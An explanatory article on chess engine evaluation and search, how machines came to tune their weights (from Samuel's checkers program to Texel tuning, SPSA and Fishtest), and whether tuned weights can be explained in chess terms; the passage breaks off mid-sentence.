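# Chess engines and the limits of readable code: does a transparent architecture amount to an understood system?

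## What is inside a chess engine, and what would it mean to understand one?

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with a score. Engines surpassed human players long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Lai (2015) wrote in *Giraffe*, a thesis on an engine that taught itself to play, that the best humans stood no realistic chance against an engine on a phone.

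Classical engines, which dominated until 2020, have two parts. The *evaluation function* scores a position without looking ahead. The *search* looks ahead through possible moves and compares the positions reached. In a *hand-crafted* evaluation, people wrote and named the *features*, the properties of a position that the function counts. Anyone can open the 2020 source code of Stockfish, the leading free engine, and find a line about trapped rooks, which is why people cite classical engines as examples of AI that humans understand.

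### Scoring a position

An engine needs an evaluation function because it cannot play every line out to the end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives 10^120. A machine that worked through one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. With a perfect evaluation function, one that returned win, draw or loss for any position, the engine would only have to look one move ahead. Such a function exists for the matchstick game Nim, but for chess Shannon settled for an approximation.

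The approximation is linear. It counts features, multiplies each count by a *weight*, and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each feature f is White's count minus Black's, so a positive score favours White. In *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, Shannon's weights are 900 for a queen, 500 for a rook, 300 for a bishop or knight and 100 for a pawn. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn counts 50 against its side, and each legal move (*mobility*) counts 10 in its favour. Shannon called the last two figures rough estimates. The king counts for 20,000, so nothing else can outweigh its loss.

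In one example of a rook ending, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, c7, e7, f7, g7 and h7. The letter gives a square's file, a to h from White's left, and the number gives its rank, 1 to 8 from White's side. Black is a pawn up, but the pawns on a7 and c7 are isolated, with no black pawns on the files next to them, and the black rook is stuck behind the a7 pawn. White has 24 legal moves, and Black would have 19 if it were Black's turn.

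| Feature | White | Black | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Pawns | 5 | 6 | −1 | 100 | −100 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 2 | −2 | −50 | +100 |
| Legal moves | 24 | 19 | +5 | 10 | +50 |
| **Total** | | | | | **+50** |

By this formula White stands half a pawn better, and the table accounts for every centipawn of it.

### Looking ahead

A *ply* is one move by one side. A one-ply search tries each of White's moves, scores the position after each, and picks the move with the highest score. Here it picks a bad move, rook to d8 with check. Black's only legal reply is to take the rook, but because Black's mobility has dropped from 19 to 1, the score jumps to +230, far above the score for any other White move.

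*Minimax* repairs this by assuming that the opponent wants the opposite. It scores the positions at the end of the search, gives Black the lowest score available at Black's turns and White the highest at White's, and works back to the position on the board. Here are two plies of it for three of White's 24 moves, with the replies that hurt White most:

| White's move | Black's replies, with the score after each | Value of White's move |
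|---|---|---|
| Rook to d8, check | Rook takes rook: −640 | −640 |
| Rook to d7 | Rook to b8: −40; pawn to a5: +10 | −40 |
| Pawn to h3 | Rook to d8: −20; rook to b8: −10 | −20 |

Of the three, the search returns the pawn move. One extra ply has cured the blunder with the check.

It has not fixed much else. The rook move to d7 attacks two pawns that Black cannot both defend, but the capture comes on the third ply, after the search has stopped. The −20 in the last row depends on Black putting a rook on d8, opposite White's, where it has plenty of moves but White immediately takes it with checkmate. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*. As Lai points out, searching deeper does not get rid of it, because the search always stops somewhere.

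The usual remedy is *quiescence search*. At the last ply the engine keeps searching, but only through captures and other violent moves, and scores the position once it is quiet. Shannon had already seen the need for something like this, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is a queen ahead for one ply, and the score at that moment is meaningless. Engine developers still disagree about which moves to include besides captures (checks, promotions, pawns one step from promoting). In the rook ending, searching captures is enough to show that Black's rook move to d8 is a blunder, and the best reply in the last row becomes the rook move to b8.

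### The parts of Stockfish's evaluation

Shannon's formula is a few lines long, while the hand-crafted evaluation in Stockfish 12, from 2020, takes up most of a 1,092-line file, which is online in the source archive of Debian, a Linux distribution. The basic structure has hardly changed since Shannon's. In *Chess*, a page of University of Vermont course notes, Cafiero (2026) prints the middlegame half of the evaluation as eleven lines of addition, most of them White's total for some family of features minus Black's.

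The first term is material, adjusted for combinations of pieces, so two bishops together earn more than twice what one does. Piece-square tables then add a bonus or penalty for the square each piece stands on, whatever else is on the board. Other terms cover pawn structure and each type of piece. A rook, for example, earns a bonus on a file without pawns. Mobility counts the squares a piece attacks, excluding some squares, such as those enemy pawns guard. King safety, threats against enemy pieces, space (safe squares in the centre of a side's own half) and passed pawns each have their own routine. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn in front of it on its own or a neighbouring file, so it has the best chance of promoting. The last term, "winnable", adjusts for how easily a side could turn its advantage into a win.

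Nearly every weight is a pair, one number for the middlegame and one for the endgame. A passed pawn on its fourth rank earns 17 and 39; on its seventh, 277 and 260. (These are internal units, which the program divides by the endgame value of a pawn when it prints them.) A rook that attacks 14 useful squares earns 62 in the middlegame and 172 in the endgame. The program adds up the two columns separately and blends the totals:

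score = p × middlegame total + (1 − p) × s × endgame total

Here p falls from 1, with most of the pieces still on the board, to 0. In the forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, Eelco de Groot explains that p changes linearly between two limits on the remaining pieces, which the thread gives as 15,258 and 3,915. The factor s shrinks the endgame total in positions that tend to end in draws, such as when each side has one bishop and the two move on opposite colours. Halfway between the limits, with s at 1, the rook's 62 and 172 average to 117.

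Some of this is nonlinear. The king safety code computes a number called king danger from more than a dozen inputs, and if it exceeds 100, the code subtracts its square, divided by 4,096, from the middlegame total. A danger of 1,000 subtracts 244 units and a danger of 2,000 subtracts 976, so the effect of one more attacker depends on how many are already there. One of the inputs is the difference in mobility, so mobility counts twice, both directly and through king danger. When material and pawns alone put one side far enough ahead, the program skips the remaining features.

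Still, the whole evaluation is *legible*, meaning that a person can read its parts and name them. The file contains a function that prints the score of any position term by term. An interactive guide has let anyone enter a position in a web browser and explore the tree of terms since April 2017, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for engine authors. The developers deleted this evaluation some years after a neural network had taken over most of its work. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note on the change, called the evaluation "probably the best of its class" and put it at roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code.

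### Three senses of transparency

A classical chess engine seems to deserve the word "interpretable" if any strong game-playing program does. Zachary Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several ideas and that anyone who uses it should pick one. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a classical engine does very differently on each.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The score of the rook ending easily meets this standard. Stockfish's evaluation of a single position might take a patient person an afternoon. The engine as a whole fails, because it evaluates millions of positions per second, and at one afternoon each a person would need thousands of years to retrace a second of search. Lipton notes that simulatability can refer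 to the size of the model or to the length of the computation behind one output, and gives the example of decision trees, which can be enormous even though any one path through them is short. A chess engine is the reverse, since its code is short enough to read but the computation behind one move is far too long to follow.

A system can also be too large to understand. Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a long enough list of rules may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules.

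*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The hand-crafted evaluation mostly meets this standard, which is probably what people have in mind when they call chess engines understandable. But even when a feature is easy to explain, its weight may not be. In Stockfish's table of attackers near the enemy king, a knight counts 81 and a queen 10. The code comments explain what these numbers multiply, but not why the strongest piece gets such a small one. By 2020, automatic tuning had set many such numbers.

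Each weight also depends on the other features in the model. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can make vaccination look harmful or protective, depending on whether it also includes old age and infancy. Stockfish's mobility bonus is the value given to mobility when the king danger term already accounts for it, so the right bonus would presumably change if king danger were removed. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* page similarly warns that hidden dependencies between features make an evaluation hard to maintain.

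For Lipton, *algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no one can offer that guarantee for deep networks. Later writers use the term more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to the procedure that produces a model's output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) to the mathematical process that leads from input to output. Both senses apply to a chess engine, where the learning algorithm is whatever method set the weights and the procedure is the search. Some properties of the search are certain. For example, a full minimax search to nine plies finds every forced mate in five moves, whatever weights the evaluation uses.

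### Three things to predict

A system is *predictable* when someone can state, before running it, what it will do in a given class of cases. It is *understood* when someone can also explain that behaviour from the system's parts. With a chess engine, one might want to predict the exact move, the result of a game or match, or the kinds of position in which the engine will go wrong. Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others, so it is useful to ask which kind of legibility supports which prediction.

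An engine's exact move is the hardest thing to predict about it. Shannon observed that the machine, as first described, would always make the same move in the same position, and that its designer could in principle calculate that move. In practice, the calculation would take far too long. Decomposability helps little here because the engine chooses a move by comparing a great many scores, and someone who understood any one score would still have to compare them all.

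Results are another matter, and predicting them takes no legibility at all. The Elo system rates players so that the gap d between two ratings gives the stronger one's expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That is 58.5 points out of 100, or a gap of about 60 Elo, which can be used to forecast the next match between the same two engines under the same conditions without reading their code. Stockfish's displayed scores now work in a similar way. An advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, on a scale the developers fitted to games the engine had played against itself.

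Reading the code may be most useful for predicting failures. Failures also matter for trust, which, as Lipton remarks, can depend on *which* cases a model gets right as well as on how many. Anyone who knows that a search stops after two plies and has no quiescence search can predict that it will misjudge positions with a capture pending. Real engines have subtler weaknesses of the same sort. Stockfish drops unpromising moves or searches them less deeply, so at high depths it follows only about 1.5 moves per ply. According to the project, it throws away over 90% of moves and therefore misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth, so the guarantee about mates in five does not apply to Stockfish.

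Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) document an example of this in *Chess AI*. They gave Stockfish 14 Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame study in which White wins by a long forced line with a sacrifice on the third move. At a nominal depth of 30 plies, after 77 seconds, the winning first move was not among the engine's top five, and the score favoured Black by 2.84 pawns. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, the engine had found the right move and scored it at +3.99 for White. The paper attributes the delay to the rules that concentrate the search on promising branches. One of these rules reduces the search depth for moves that come late in the engine's ordering, and the sacrifice probably comes late because the alternatives leave White with more material.

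Stockfish 14 already relied mainly on a neural network for its evaluation, but the explanation draws only on the search procedure, so it does not need the evaluation to be readable. The explanation also came after the event. Nobody reading that rule beforehand would have picked out this particular puzzle, though a careful reader could well have named its class, long wins that depend on an early sacrifice.

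## How did machines come to set the weights?

Shannon chose the weights in the 1950 formula by judgement, and for decades most chess programmers did much the same, adjusting the weights after watching their programs play. Machines gradually took over this work. Some programs adjusted their weights to match the moves of strong players, others to fit the results of finished games, and others by playing long matches between versions with slightly different weights. People still chose and named the features, so the evaluations stayed readable, but they set fewer and fewer of the weights by their own judgement about chess.

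### Samuel's checkers player

Programs that adjust their own weights are almost as old as Shannon's paper. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that started with the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. Samuel did not tell the program how much each feature mattered, or even whether the feature was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of practice, the program played better than Samuel did.

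The evaluation was a weighted sum like Shannon's, combining the count of pieces with 38 other terms. Only 16 of the 38 were active at a time, and the other 22 were kept on a reserve list. The program played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. It compared the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, which Samuel took to be more reliable. If the look-ahead score was higher, terms that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. The program tracked how well each term's sign agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record. After every move it added one to a tally for the term with the poorest record, and a term whose tally reached eight went to the back of the reserve list.

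Samuel fixed the sign of the piece count by hand because the sign defined the program's task. With the sign reversed, the program would have played give-away checkers, and practice would only have made it better at giving pieces away.

The other weights fluctuated widely. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed. By the end of the series, people were calling the program a better-than-average player, even though its weights partly contradicted the ones it had used a few games earlier. Samuel then slowed the introduction of new terms and made several other fixes, and the next series was much more stable.

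Not every term meant something to a checkers player. Samuel had found some of them more or less by accident, such as the second moment of the pieces about a diagonal, which measures how far the pieces are spread from that line.

### Deep Thought, Deep Blue and the moves of grandmasters

Samuel's 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the weighted sum with tables of combined features. It also relied more on "book learning", in which the program learns from experts' recorded moves. This method assumes that a program will play better if it agrees with experts more often.

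The Carnegie Mellon University team that built Deep Thought tried this in chess. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Its hardware held nearly 40,000 programmable numbers, but the team derived them all from about 100 parameters. In the spring of 1988, team member Andreas Nowatzyk wrote a program to set those parameters from about 868 grandmaster games.

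With a correct score for every position, the team could have used ordinary least squares to find the weights that minimised the squared differences between the program's scores and the correct ones. Nobody could supply those scores, so the team used the winner of each game as a stand-in, assuming that the winner's move should score higher than the alternatives. The tuning program examined every legal move with a three-ply search plus quiescence search. When another move scored higher than the winner's, the program raised the target score of the winner's move a little, lowered the targets of the others, and solved for the weights that came closest to the targets. It then repeated the process with the new weights.

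The first version agreed with the grandmasters more often but played no better. Later versions played somewhat better, but the scores of good and bad moves grew closer together, and the team had to add a correction to keep them apart. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, although agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. Features that rarely occurred in the 868 games could end up with quite wrong weights. But when the program filled in whole tables square by square, Murray Campbell, who had written the evaluation, recognised in the resulting curves some known chess rules that were missing from the original.

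According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach on the checkers program Chinook in 1990, but it never produced weights as good as the ones they had tuned by hand.

Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor at IBM, had a much larger evaluation, and people set most of it. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) puts the number of features at around 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996 and about 8,000 in the version that won in 1997. There are 8,150 settable parameters, from 54 registers and 8,096 table entries, but some of these refer to impossible situations, such as a pawn on its own first rank. The rest were still too many to set one at a time, so a separate program filled them in before each search, using rules that tied groups of values together.

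The team created or tuned "the large majority" of the features and weights by hand, with help from two automatic tools. One varied selected weights in search of better values and flagged the features whose weights never settled. The team took this as a hint that those features needed more context, and reworked mobility, king safety and the rules for rooks on files. The other tool tuned the weights for the pawns that shelter the king by comparing the program's preferences with desired moves. Its results showed that the hand-set values were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the 1997 match. Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that this improved the program's play, but they describe the overall tuning as far from complete.

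### Forty million weights in shogi

Copying experts worked far better in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, set more than forty million weights this way for their program Bonanza. The features are simple. Each one records that certain pieces stand on certain squares:

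| Kind of feature | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Value of each type of piece | 13 |
| A king and one other piece | 60,876 |
| Both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| A king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

The method takes an expert's move and compares it with every legal alternative. Let x be the search score of the expert's move minus that of the alternative. The pair then contributes

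T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax))

to the total that the method minimises. If the expert's move scores far higher, T is close to 0, and if it scores far lower, T is close to 1. The total therefore roughly counts the alternatives that the program wrongly rates above the expert's choice, but unlike a plain count it changes smoothly with the weights. In each round the program runs a shallow search on every training position, works out in which direction each weight should go, and moves it by a single unit. A constraint holds the 13 piece values at a fixed sum. A penalty pulls every other weight towards zero unless the games give it a reason to be somewhere else.

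The training set held 47,566 games with about 4.5 million expert moves, and the computation took about a week on a workstation. The finished program picked the expert's move in 37% of unseen positions. The penalty was essential because without it, agreement with the experts on unseen games began to fall after about 50 rounds, while agreement on the training games kept rising. With it, 96.3% of the weights ended at exactly zero, leaving around 1.7 million nonzero.

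Better imitation also led to better play here, which the Deep Thought team had not been able to count on. At equal search depth, the version with the 44 million three-piece weights won roughly 80% of its games against the version without them. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2013, and in the five championships up to then no program with a conventional hand-crafted evaluation had finished in the top five. In a small chess trial, adding 39,312 weights to the engine Crafty improved it only moderately. Hoki and Kaneko had expected this because Crafty's evaluation was already well tuned.

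Anyone can read a single shogi weight. For example, one gives the value of having the king on b2 and two gold generals (pieces that guard the king well) on c2 and b4. But a single position can involve up to 2,800 weights, so few people would care to check the sum behind even one score. A shorter list might do nearly as well. The mathematician Ingo Althöfer, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, described a theorem that every long linear evaluation contains a small set of terms that is almost as good, given the right weights. The theorem proves that such a set exists but does not identify its terms.

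### Texel's method

Peter Österlund got a decent evaluation for his chess engine Texel by fitting wins and losses, and he posted the method on a computer chess forum in January 2014. As late as that March, Hoki and Kaneko knew of no such evaluation for any chess-like game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* reprints Österlund's method. Michael Buro had used a similar regression for the board game Othello in 1995, and Miguel Ballicora had proposed one for the chess engine Gaviota in 2009, but Österlund's version caught on.

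The method needs no grandmasters, only games that the engine has already played against itself in ordinary testing. It goes as follows:

1. Take 64,000 fast games and extract every position, except those from the opening book and those where the engine had already found a forced mate. This gives about 8.8 million positions, or 140 per game.
2. Label each position with the result R of its game: 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw, 0 if Black won.
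3. Run a quiescence search on each position to get a score q in centipawns, and convert q into a predicted result with the S-shaped curve σ(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400)).
4. Average the squared errors over all N positions: E = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − σ(qᵢ))².
5. Find the constant K that makes E smallest for the existing weights, and never change it again.
6. Add 1 to the first weight. If E falls, keep the change. If not, try subtracting 1 instead. Do the same for every other weight, and go round again until no single step helps.

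Österlund found K = 1.13, which gives a predicted result of 0.50 for a score of 0, 0.66 for a lead of 100 centipawns, and 0.88 for a lead of 300. A position where White is 100 centipawns ahead adds (1 − 0.66)², or about 0.12, to the sum if White wins and about 0.43 if White loses.

Suppose an engine gives no bonus for having two bishops against a bishop and a knight, and so predicts 0.50 in positions that it otherwise scores as level, but the side with the two bishops actually averages 0.57 in those games. The error is smallest when the prediction is also 0.57, which the curve reaches at 43 centipawns. The fit therefore sets the bonus at about 43, without anyone having to judge what the two bishops are worth. In a real run, the positions differ in hundreds of other ways, and the fit adjusts all the weights together.

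Texel had around 400 parameters, and a run usually took no more than six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund guessed that CLOP, a tuner that works by playing games, would need at least ten years for the same job. Measured over matches of 32,000 games, the gains were:

| Change | Elo gained |
|---|---|
| Most of the parameters opened to the fit | 24.6 |
| Further parameters, in three stages | 12.6 |
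| New positions from more recent games | 12.8 |
| Positions with unsettled scores no longer left out | 39.4 |
| Separate queen tables for middlegame and endgame | 10.2 |
| **Total** | **99.6** |

Tuning made Texel 99.6 Elo points stronger in total, which by the Elo formula corresponds to a score of 64% against the earlier version. The largest gain came from restoring positions that Österlund had mistakenly excluded as noise because their quiescence score differed too much from the score in the game. The engine meets such positions all the time, and it plays better if its weights account for them. Österlund could not say whether the total gain showed that the method was good or that Texel's old weights had been particularly bad.

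Österlund's main worry was that correlation is not causation. A feature may be common in won games without helping to win them. The fit would still give it a positive weight, and the engine would then aim for positions that do it no good. (The fit did return some very odd weights, including a heavy penalty for a queen on one particular square.) Another worry was that the engine learns only from its own games. If it cannot win with bishop and knight against a bare king, all those games end in draws, and the fit scores the ending as a draw.

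Stepping 400 weights up and down one at a time is slow, and calculus can replace it. For a linear evaluation, the pull that position i exerts on weight j is proportional to

(Rᵢ − σᵢ) × σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) × fᵢⱼ

The first factor is how wrong the prediction was. The second is largest when the prediction is near 0.5, so lopsided positions have little effect. The third is how much of feature j the position contains. Summing the product of these factors over all positions gives the direction in which to move each weight, so the tuner can adjust all the weights at once.

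Nonlinear terms, such as Stockfish's squared king danger, complicate tuning because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of others. In August 2020, Andrew Grant's *Evaluation & Tuning in Chess Engines* gave the derivatives needed to tune such terms in the engine Ethereal. Grant's tuner used AdaGrad, which sets each weight's step size according to the size of its past gradients. Tuning the linear terms gained about 10.0 Elo, king safety another 3.4, and all the terms together, including one that adjusts for the complexity of the position, a further 2.3.

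Grant also changed the data. The tuner took ten random positions from each fast game, searched each one to depth 12, played out the best line it found, and stored the final position. Other engines could use the same files. Grant reported that one such engine, Weiss, gained about 50 Elo from its first run with the new tuner. Weiss's developers still chose which features their engine counted, but the weights reflected games that someone else had generated.

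### Tuning by playing

Fitting works for evaluation weights because each position has features and a known result. Search constants, such as the number of plies to cut from the search of an unpromising move, don't correspond to any feature of a position, so the only way to find out whether a value is good is to let the engine search with it.

In *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010), David-Tabibi, Koppel and Netanyahu used a genetic algorithm to set 18 search constants in the engine Falcon. They wrote the constants as a string of 70 bits and started with ten random strings. Falcon searched 879 tactical puzzles using each string's settings, and the fewer positions it examined before finding the right moves, the more likely that string was to pass its bits on to the next generation. After 50 generations, Falcon with the best string played 300 games against the original version, whose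 constants had taken eight years to tune by hand, and won 152.5 to 147.5. A match of that length is uncertain by about 30 Elo either way, so the result is best read as a tie. The algorithm also arrived at an unusually aggressive setting that Falcon's developers had already found to suit their engine. David-Tabibi and colleagues warned that the constants would not necessarily suit another program, since the best search settings depend on the evaluation, among other things.

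Stockfish's developers tune the engine with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA*, recommended it for game programs because it needs no formula for the gradient and is easy to implement. Joona Kiiski, one of Stockfish's original developers, introduced it to the engine in 2011. SPSA can tune evaluation weights and search constants in the same run.

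Each step begins with a coin toss for every parameter, which gives a random sign Δ of +1 or −1. The tuner then makes two versions of the engine:

θ⁺ = θ + cΔ and θ⁻ = θ − cΔ

Here θ is the list of current values and c is the size of the disturbance, which can differ between parameters. The two versions play each other. If m is the number of games that θ⁺ wins minus the number it loses, the update is

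θ ← θ + r × c × m × Δ

where r is a small rate. Both r and c shrink as the run goes on. In Stockfish's own testing system, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains, one step is a match of just two games.

An engine might have three parameters to tune: a knight's value of 300, a rook bonus of 20 and a search constant of 1,000, with disturbances of 10, 4 and 50. If the coins come up plus, minus, plus, the first version plays with 310, 16 and 1,050, and the second with 290, 24 and 950. If the first version wins one game and draws the other, m = 1. With r at 0.01, the new values are 300.1, 19.96 and 1,000.5.

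This works because the signs are random. A single win could have come from any of the three changes, or from luck, but over thousands of steps the effects of the other parameters cancel out. If the knight's value really should be higher, the version with the higher value will therefore win slightly more often than it loses. If gⱼ is the true benefit of raising parameter j, then m averages about 2cΣgⱼΔⱼ for a common c. Multiplying that by Δᵢ and averaging over the coin tosses leaves only 2cgᵢ. A step takes two games whether there are three parameters or three hundred, while testing each parameter separately would take a match for every one.

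Tuning results are noisy. A poster in the forum thread *How many games do you use in order to tune one parameter* recalled an attempt to tune 12 of Stockfish's parameters with 200,000 games that had "ended up badly". Developers have found ways to make the signal clearer. Tuning runs now tend to use long games, which mostly end in draws, so a version seldom wins unless its changes are in the right direction. For tables of related values, the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish's Tuning Method* describes how to tune two numbers instead of dozens. One is added to every entry, and the other scales the whole table by a percentage.

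### Fishtest

The values SPSA proposes are adopted only if they pass the same test as any other change to Stockfish, on a system called Fishtest. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, volunteers install a program that fetches the current and modified versions of Stockfish, compiles both, plays them against each other and uploads the results. The system started in 2013, and Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the next twelve months. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time.

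Testing needs so many games because the typical improvement is tiny. By the Elo formula, a change worth 2 Elo has an expected score of 0.5029, or about 503 points from 1,000 games, compared with 500 for a worthless change. When half the games are draws, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the average over n games has a standard deviation of 0.35/√n. To accept a true 2 Elo gain 95% of the time and a worthless change only 5% of the time, a test needs the gap of 0.0029 to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the average, which takes about 160,000 games. Fishtest reduces this number by playing each opening twice with colours reversed, so that an opening that favours White helps each version once. In one recent test this lowered the effective standard deviation per game to 0.26, which would cut the requirement to about 86,000 games. With either method, detecting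 a 1 Elo gain would take four times as many games.

Fishtest uses a sequential test, which can stop at any time, because playing a fixed number of games would waste a lot of computing on changes that are obviously bad. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth 0 and that it is worth 2. The change passes once the results so far are 19 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and fails once they are 19 times as probable under the first as under the second. Fishtest tracks the natural logarithm of this ratio, so the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* gives the test's full name as the generalized sequential probability ratio test. "Generalized" means it replaces unknown quantities, such as the share of draws, with their most likely values given the results so far.

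The 0 and 2 are in "normalized Elo", which measures a gain relative to the spread of the results. Write t for the average score minus 0.5, divided by the standard deviation per game. One unit of normalized Elo is then a t of about 1/347, and the logarithm is roughly

n × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

where t₀ and t₁ stand for the two hypotheses.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) records an example, a change to the search from December 2025. The new version won 36,860 short games, lost 36,390 and drew 67,870, so n = 141,120 and t = 0.00648. The hypotheses were t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 0.00576. The formula gives 2.93, which matches the record, and the change passed. It then passed a second, slightly stricter test after 66,576 long games. In ordinary Elo, the gain is about 1.2 in short games and 2.0 in long ones. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because a test that stops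 as soon as the results look good will often stop on a lucky run.

Passing both tests is strong evidence that the new version wins more. If the tests' error rates are no higher than intended, a worthless change passes the first test 5% of the time and both tests less than once in 400 tries. Few claims about hand-set weights had this kind of evidence.

But the test measures only whether the new version wins more. The old version still won 36,390 of those short games. The change may have helped in some kinds of position and hurt in others, and it would still pass if it helped on balance. The developers' note describes the change in one sentence, as scaling up a reduction in search depth at nodes where the engine expects to have to search every move. The rest of the note is test results and links. The developer who wrote the change may well have had a reason to try it, but Fishtest did not require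 one, and the games could not have shown whether the reason was right.

### The constants in the current Stockfish

Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026 and is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. A neural network now evaluates positions, but the search is still code that people write and can read, full of constants such as thresholds and reductions. Developers think up the rules, tuning runs adjust many of the constants in batches, and a new batch goes in only if it passes testing on Fishtest. Adjustment continues after tuning, because since version 18 Stockfish has made heavy use of "correction history", which changes evaluations during a search according to patterns found in that search.

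One batch of new constants went in on February 18, 2026 under the title "VVLTC tune". VVLTC stands for "very, very long time control", in which the engine gets far more time per move than usual. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) lists three matches for the batch. The new constants passed twice at the long time control, with 5,638 wins to 5,387 losses and then 8,784 to 8,499, a gain of 3 or 4 Elo. They lost the third match, played at a short time control (STC), with 4,420 wins to 4,704 losses, or between 5 and 6 Elo. The developers had expected this loss, labelling the match "Verify Elo loss at STC", and they adopted the constants anyway.

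## Can anyone say why a tuned weight has its value?

A tuned weight's value can always be explained by how it was tuned. In Peter Österlund's engine Texel, a weight has its value because no other value the tuner tried brought the engine's predictions closer to the results of its games. But people who read an evaluation usually want a reason in terms of chess, and for some of Texel's weights Österlund had none. Posts reprinted on the Chess Programming Wiki mention four weights that looked odd. The last column of the table below uses Texel's own curve to show what each weight implies for White if everything else is equal.

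| What White has | Weight (centipawns) | Predicted result for White |
|---|---|---|
| Queen on b7 or g7, middlegame | −128 | 0.30 |
| King on b8, middlegame | +200 | 0.79 |
| Knight on a8, middlegame | −223 | 0.19 |
| A won pawn race | +157 | 0.74 |

A king on the enemy's back rank in the middlegame is normally in great danger, yet this weight makes White the clear favourite. The pawn race bonus is supposed to apply only when one side can promote a pawn and the other cannot. The side that can promote should win almost every time, so the bonus would have to be much larger to reflect that.

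Österlund guessed that the penalty of 128 for a white queen on b7 roughly cancels a pawn that White has won but is about to lose. Early in a game, a white queen on b7 has almost always just taken a "poisoned pawn" there. Black attacks the queen with a rook from b8, the queen leaves, and the rook takes White's pawn on b2. A quiescence search limited to captures misses this loss because Black's first move is not a capture.

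If the guess is right, the weight makes up for a rule about poisoned pawns that Texel lacks, and is a poor measure of how good b7 is for a queen. Österlund warned that such a weight improves the average score but causes large errors in the rare positions where the queen is on b7 for some other reason. The value for g7 seems even less reliable. The table gives g7 the same number as b7, although a white queen on g7 may well be next to Black's castled king.

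Österlund had not investigated the cause. One test would be to remove the positions where the queen has just captured on b7, refit the weights, and see whether the penalty shrinks. A similar explanation might apply to the knight, since a white knight usually gets to a8 by taking the rook in the corner and often cannot get out again.

### Features that go with winning

Österlund worried that the fit might reward features that merely accompany winning, and gave the example of ice cream and drowning, which increase together although neither causes the other. Österlund had no example from chess and thought a correlation was at least a good hint.

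Another engine, Slow Chess, provides a likely example. *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* reports that the tuned evaluation started to favor knights on the edge of the board, where they are usually badly placed. The developer guessed that engines avoid putting a knight there unless it does something useful, such as joining an attack on the king. The training games would therefore have contained few badly placed knights on the edge, so the tuning gave knights a bonus for being there. Adding more games reduced the bonus slightly.

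Other weights fit the game results better but make the engine play worse. In *cursed parameters in Texel tuning*, a forum thread from June 2017, Koziol described changing weights by hand and keeping each change that improved the fit on a million or two positions. Several of these changes made the engine weaker in matches. A term for threatened queen checks, on the other hand, had always helped in games but made no difference to the fit. Koziol suspected that such features occur too often for the losing side. That would make sense for checks, since a player in trouble often looks for them, but Koziol did not test the idea.

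Jon Dart, who writes the engine Arasan, replied that the move that decides a game may come long after the position being scored, which makes the game's result a noisy guide to that position. Averaging over many positions removes most of this noise for common features, but much less of it for rare ones. Dart also thought Koziol's matches, of 1,000 to 4,000 games, were too short. If half the games are draws, the measured difference is uncertain by about 15 Elo either way after 1,000 games and about 8 after 4,000, so some of the curses may have been bad luck.

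### Weights that share the work

Even with perfect data, many weights have no meaning on their own. Suppose that two features are both present or both absent in nearly every training position, and that having both is worth 40 centipawns. The fit then determines the sum of the two weights very well and the split between them hardly at all:

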